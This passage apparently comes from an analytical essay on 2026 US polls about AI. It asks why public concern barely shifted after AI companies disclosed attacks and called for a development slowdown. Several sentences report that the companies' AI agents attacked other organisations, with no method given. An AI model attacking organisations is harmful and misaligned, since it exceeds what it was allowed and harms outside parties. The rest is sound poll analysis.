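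Americans may have made up their minds by the spring of 2026. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reported that AI would lose in a landslide if it ran for office. Much of the distrust is older. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a poll from summer 2023 in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos offered adults a similar choice, and 73% put safety first.

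But opinion had moved a good deal in the year before the disclosures. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. So opinion was not fixed, and it may have stopped changing because most people who were open to persuasion had already become pessimistic.

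The best evidence on how stable these opinions are comes from the *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February or March and again in June or July. Over those four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell only slightly, from 41.9% to 39.5%, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

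The second round of interviews ended three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it recorded opinion before nearly all of the summer's news and is a good baseline for a later survey.

The Quinnipiac question may also have missed a rise in fear of catastrophe, because somebody could become much more afraid of one without expecting AI to do more harm in daily life. An AI agent that attacks a company, for example, doesn't make a chatbot less useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure on human survival to compare with the 73% in September.

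YouGov has tracked this fear for longer. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same (45% and 44%). Liberals' opinion about catastrophe was therefore not settled, although a comparison across three years can't show how much of the rise happened that summer.

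### Did people follow the news?

A second possible explanation is that most people paid no attention. But in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is high for a story about the technology industry, and some people probably exaggerated. The question was about the calls for a slowdown, so the answers don't show how many people knew about the attacks.

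If the 69% is roughly right, inattention could hide a moderate change in opinion among people who followed the news, but not a large one. If the news raised the share expecting more harm than good by five points among those people and had no effect on anyone else, the rise in the whole population would be about 3.5 points, too small to detect reliably with two polls the size of Quinnipiac's. A 15-point rise among those who followed the news would add more than ten points overall, which the polls would almost certainly have detected.

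The people who followed the news were probably more worried about AI to begin with. If so, the disclosures mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

People can also hear about a danger without treating it as a priority. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Repeating the poll after the disclosures could have shown whether AI had become more important to these voters, even if their estimate of the danger had not changed.

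### Did candour cancel out the bad news?

The companies gave the public reasons to think both worse and better of them. Their AI had attacked other organisations, but they disclosed the attacks, paused some training and supported a slowdown that could cost them money. These effects on opinion could have cancelled out in the polls, as those of the withdrawn promise and the Pentagon dispute may have done for Anthropic.

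This could explain a flat result on trust, but not one on the dangers of AI. A person who finds Amodei more honest after reading his essay has more reason to believe his warning, so his candour and the bad news should both increase concern about AI.

Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports the nearest question from Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 5% said that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development and 47% said the opposite. The two polls don't show that trust itself stayed flat, because someone can trust the head of a company whose interests differ from their own.

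The Washington AI Network's poll in May is a closer comparison. In that poll, 13% had a lot of trust in the heads of AI companies, compared with 3% in Quinnipiac's. This is only weak evidence that trust fell, because the pollsters and their wording differ. Trust might have fallen further if the companies had kept quiet and journalists had discovered the attacks, but polls can't test that.

### Movement in opposite directions

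An average can also stay flat while two groups move apart. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If Democrats became slightly more worried and Republicans became less worried after Trump opposed a slowdown, the national figure could have stayed much the same.

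Rutgers found a similar pattern over a longer period. Between late 2024 and August 2026, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%. But it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Most of that period came before the disclosures, so the change of president is a more likely cause.

This explanation seems better than candour cancelling out bad news, because some numbers support it, but it has problems. Pollsters may differ in how they classify independents who lean towards a party, which would change the size of the gap between right and left. That gap was also fairly small in the Politico poll, where 61% of people on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

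Other polls in September did find concern rising overall. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, though a three-point rise could be due to chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, suggests that worry was also growing in Britain, where people don't vote for or against Trump.

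### What would tell these explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that a pollster could check.

| Explanation | What should have happened | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion was already settled | People who followed the events gave the same answers before and after | Repeated interviews with the same people |
| Most people missed the news | Only people who knew what had happened changed their minds | A short quiz about the events |
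| Candour cancelled out the bad news | People came to see the companies as more honest but less competent | Separate ratings of honesty and competence |
| The parties moved apart | Democrats became more worried and Republicans less | Identical questions, with results by party |

The Annenberg panel could provide most of this, because the researchers know what its members thought before the disclosures. Following the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. Annenberg's estimate of how much people's expectations about AI had changed was uncertain by about 4.8 points either way when it treated its two rounds as separate polls, and by about 3.7 points when it compared each person's two answers.

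Hardly any of these polls can measure the effect of the White House accord. The CBS, Politico, Reuters and AP-NORC polls finished before the signing, and Quinnipiac published its results the next day. The ABC News poll, taken afterwards, found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. But a single poll taken after the accord can't show whether people found it reassuring.

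### Honesty, marketing or an admission of failure

When an AI company calls for AI development to slow down, outsiders could take this as an honest warning, an advertisement of the company's power, or an admission that its safety work is not keeping up. None of these polls asked people which interpretation they believed, so the evidence is indirect.

Some results suggest that people believed the companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. Landymore, summarising the Politico poll, describes most Americans as "buying" AI leaders' warnings. But many Americans had wanted to slow AI down since at least 2023, when Altman was arguing against it. They may have thought that the companies had finally come to agree with them, without finding the companies any more honest.

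The low trust in company leaders fits the idea of marketing better. So does Trump's word "hoax", although he was calling the danger false, which doesn't require a theory about the companies' motives. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute gave a more specific reason for suspicion. She told Vox that OpenAI's calls for regulation always included a qualifier, such as limiting the rules to models above a certain threshold, that exempted everything it was already selling. A company could likewise support a slowdown on terms that mainly hold back its competitors.

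However, distrust doesn't prove that people dismissed the warnings. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) showed people a statement by Musk that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. People may have reacted to Amodei and Altman in the same way, believing that AI is dangerous but not wanting its developers in charge of making it safe. Quinnipiac's respondents seem to have wanted outside checks, since 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

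The evidence that people saw an admission of failure is that 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Of these polls' questions, this one comes closest to measuring whether people think safety work is on track. But "serious harm" could mean unemployment, and respondents could have had this worry without hearing any company ask for a slowdown. The question was also about how much the companies had done, and someone could think they had done far too little but still expect the government or researchers elsewhere to solve the problem in time.
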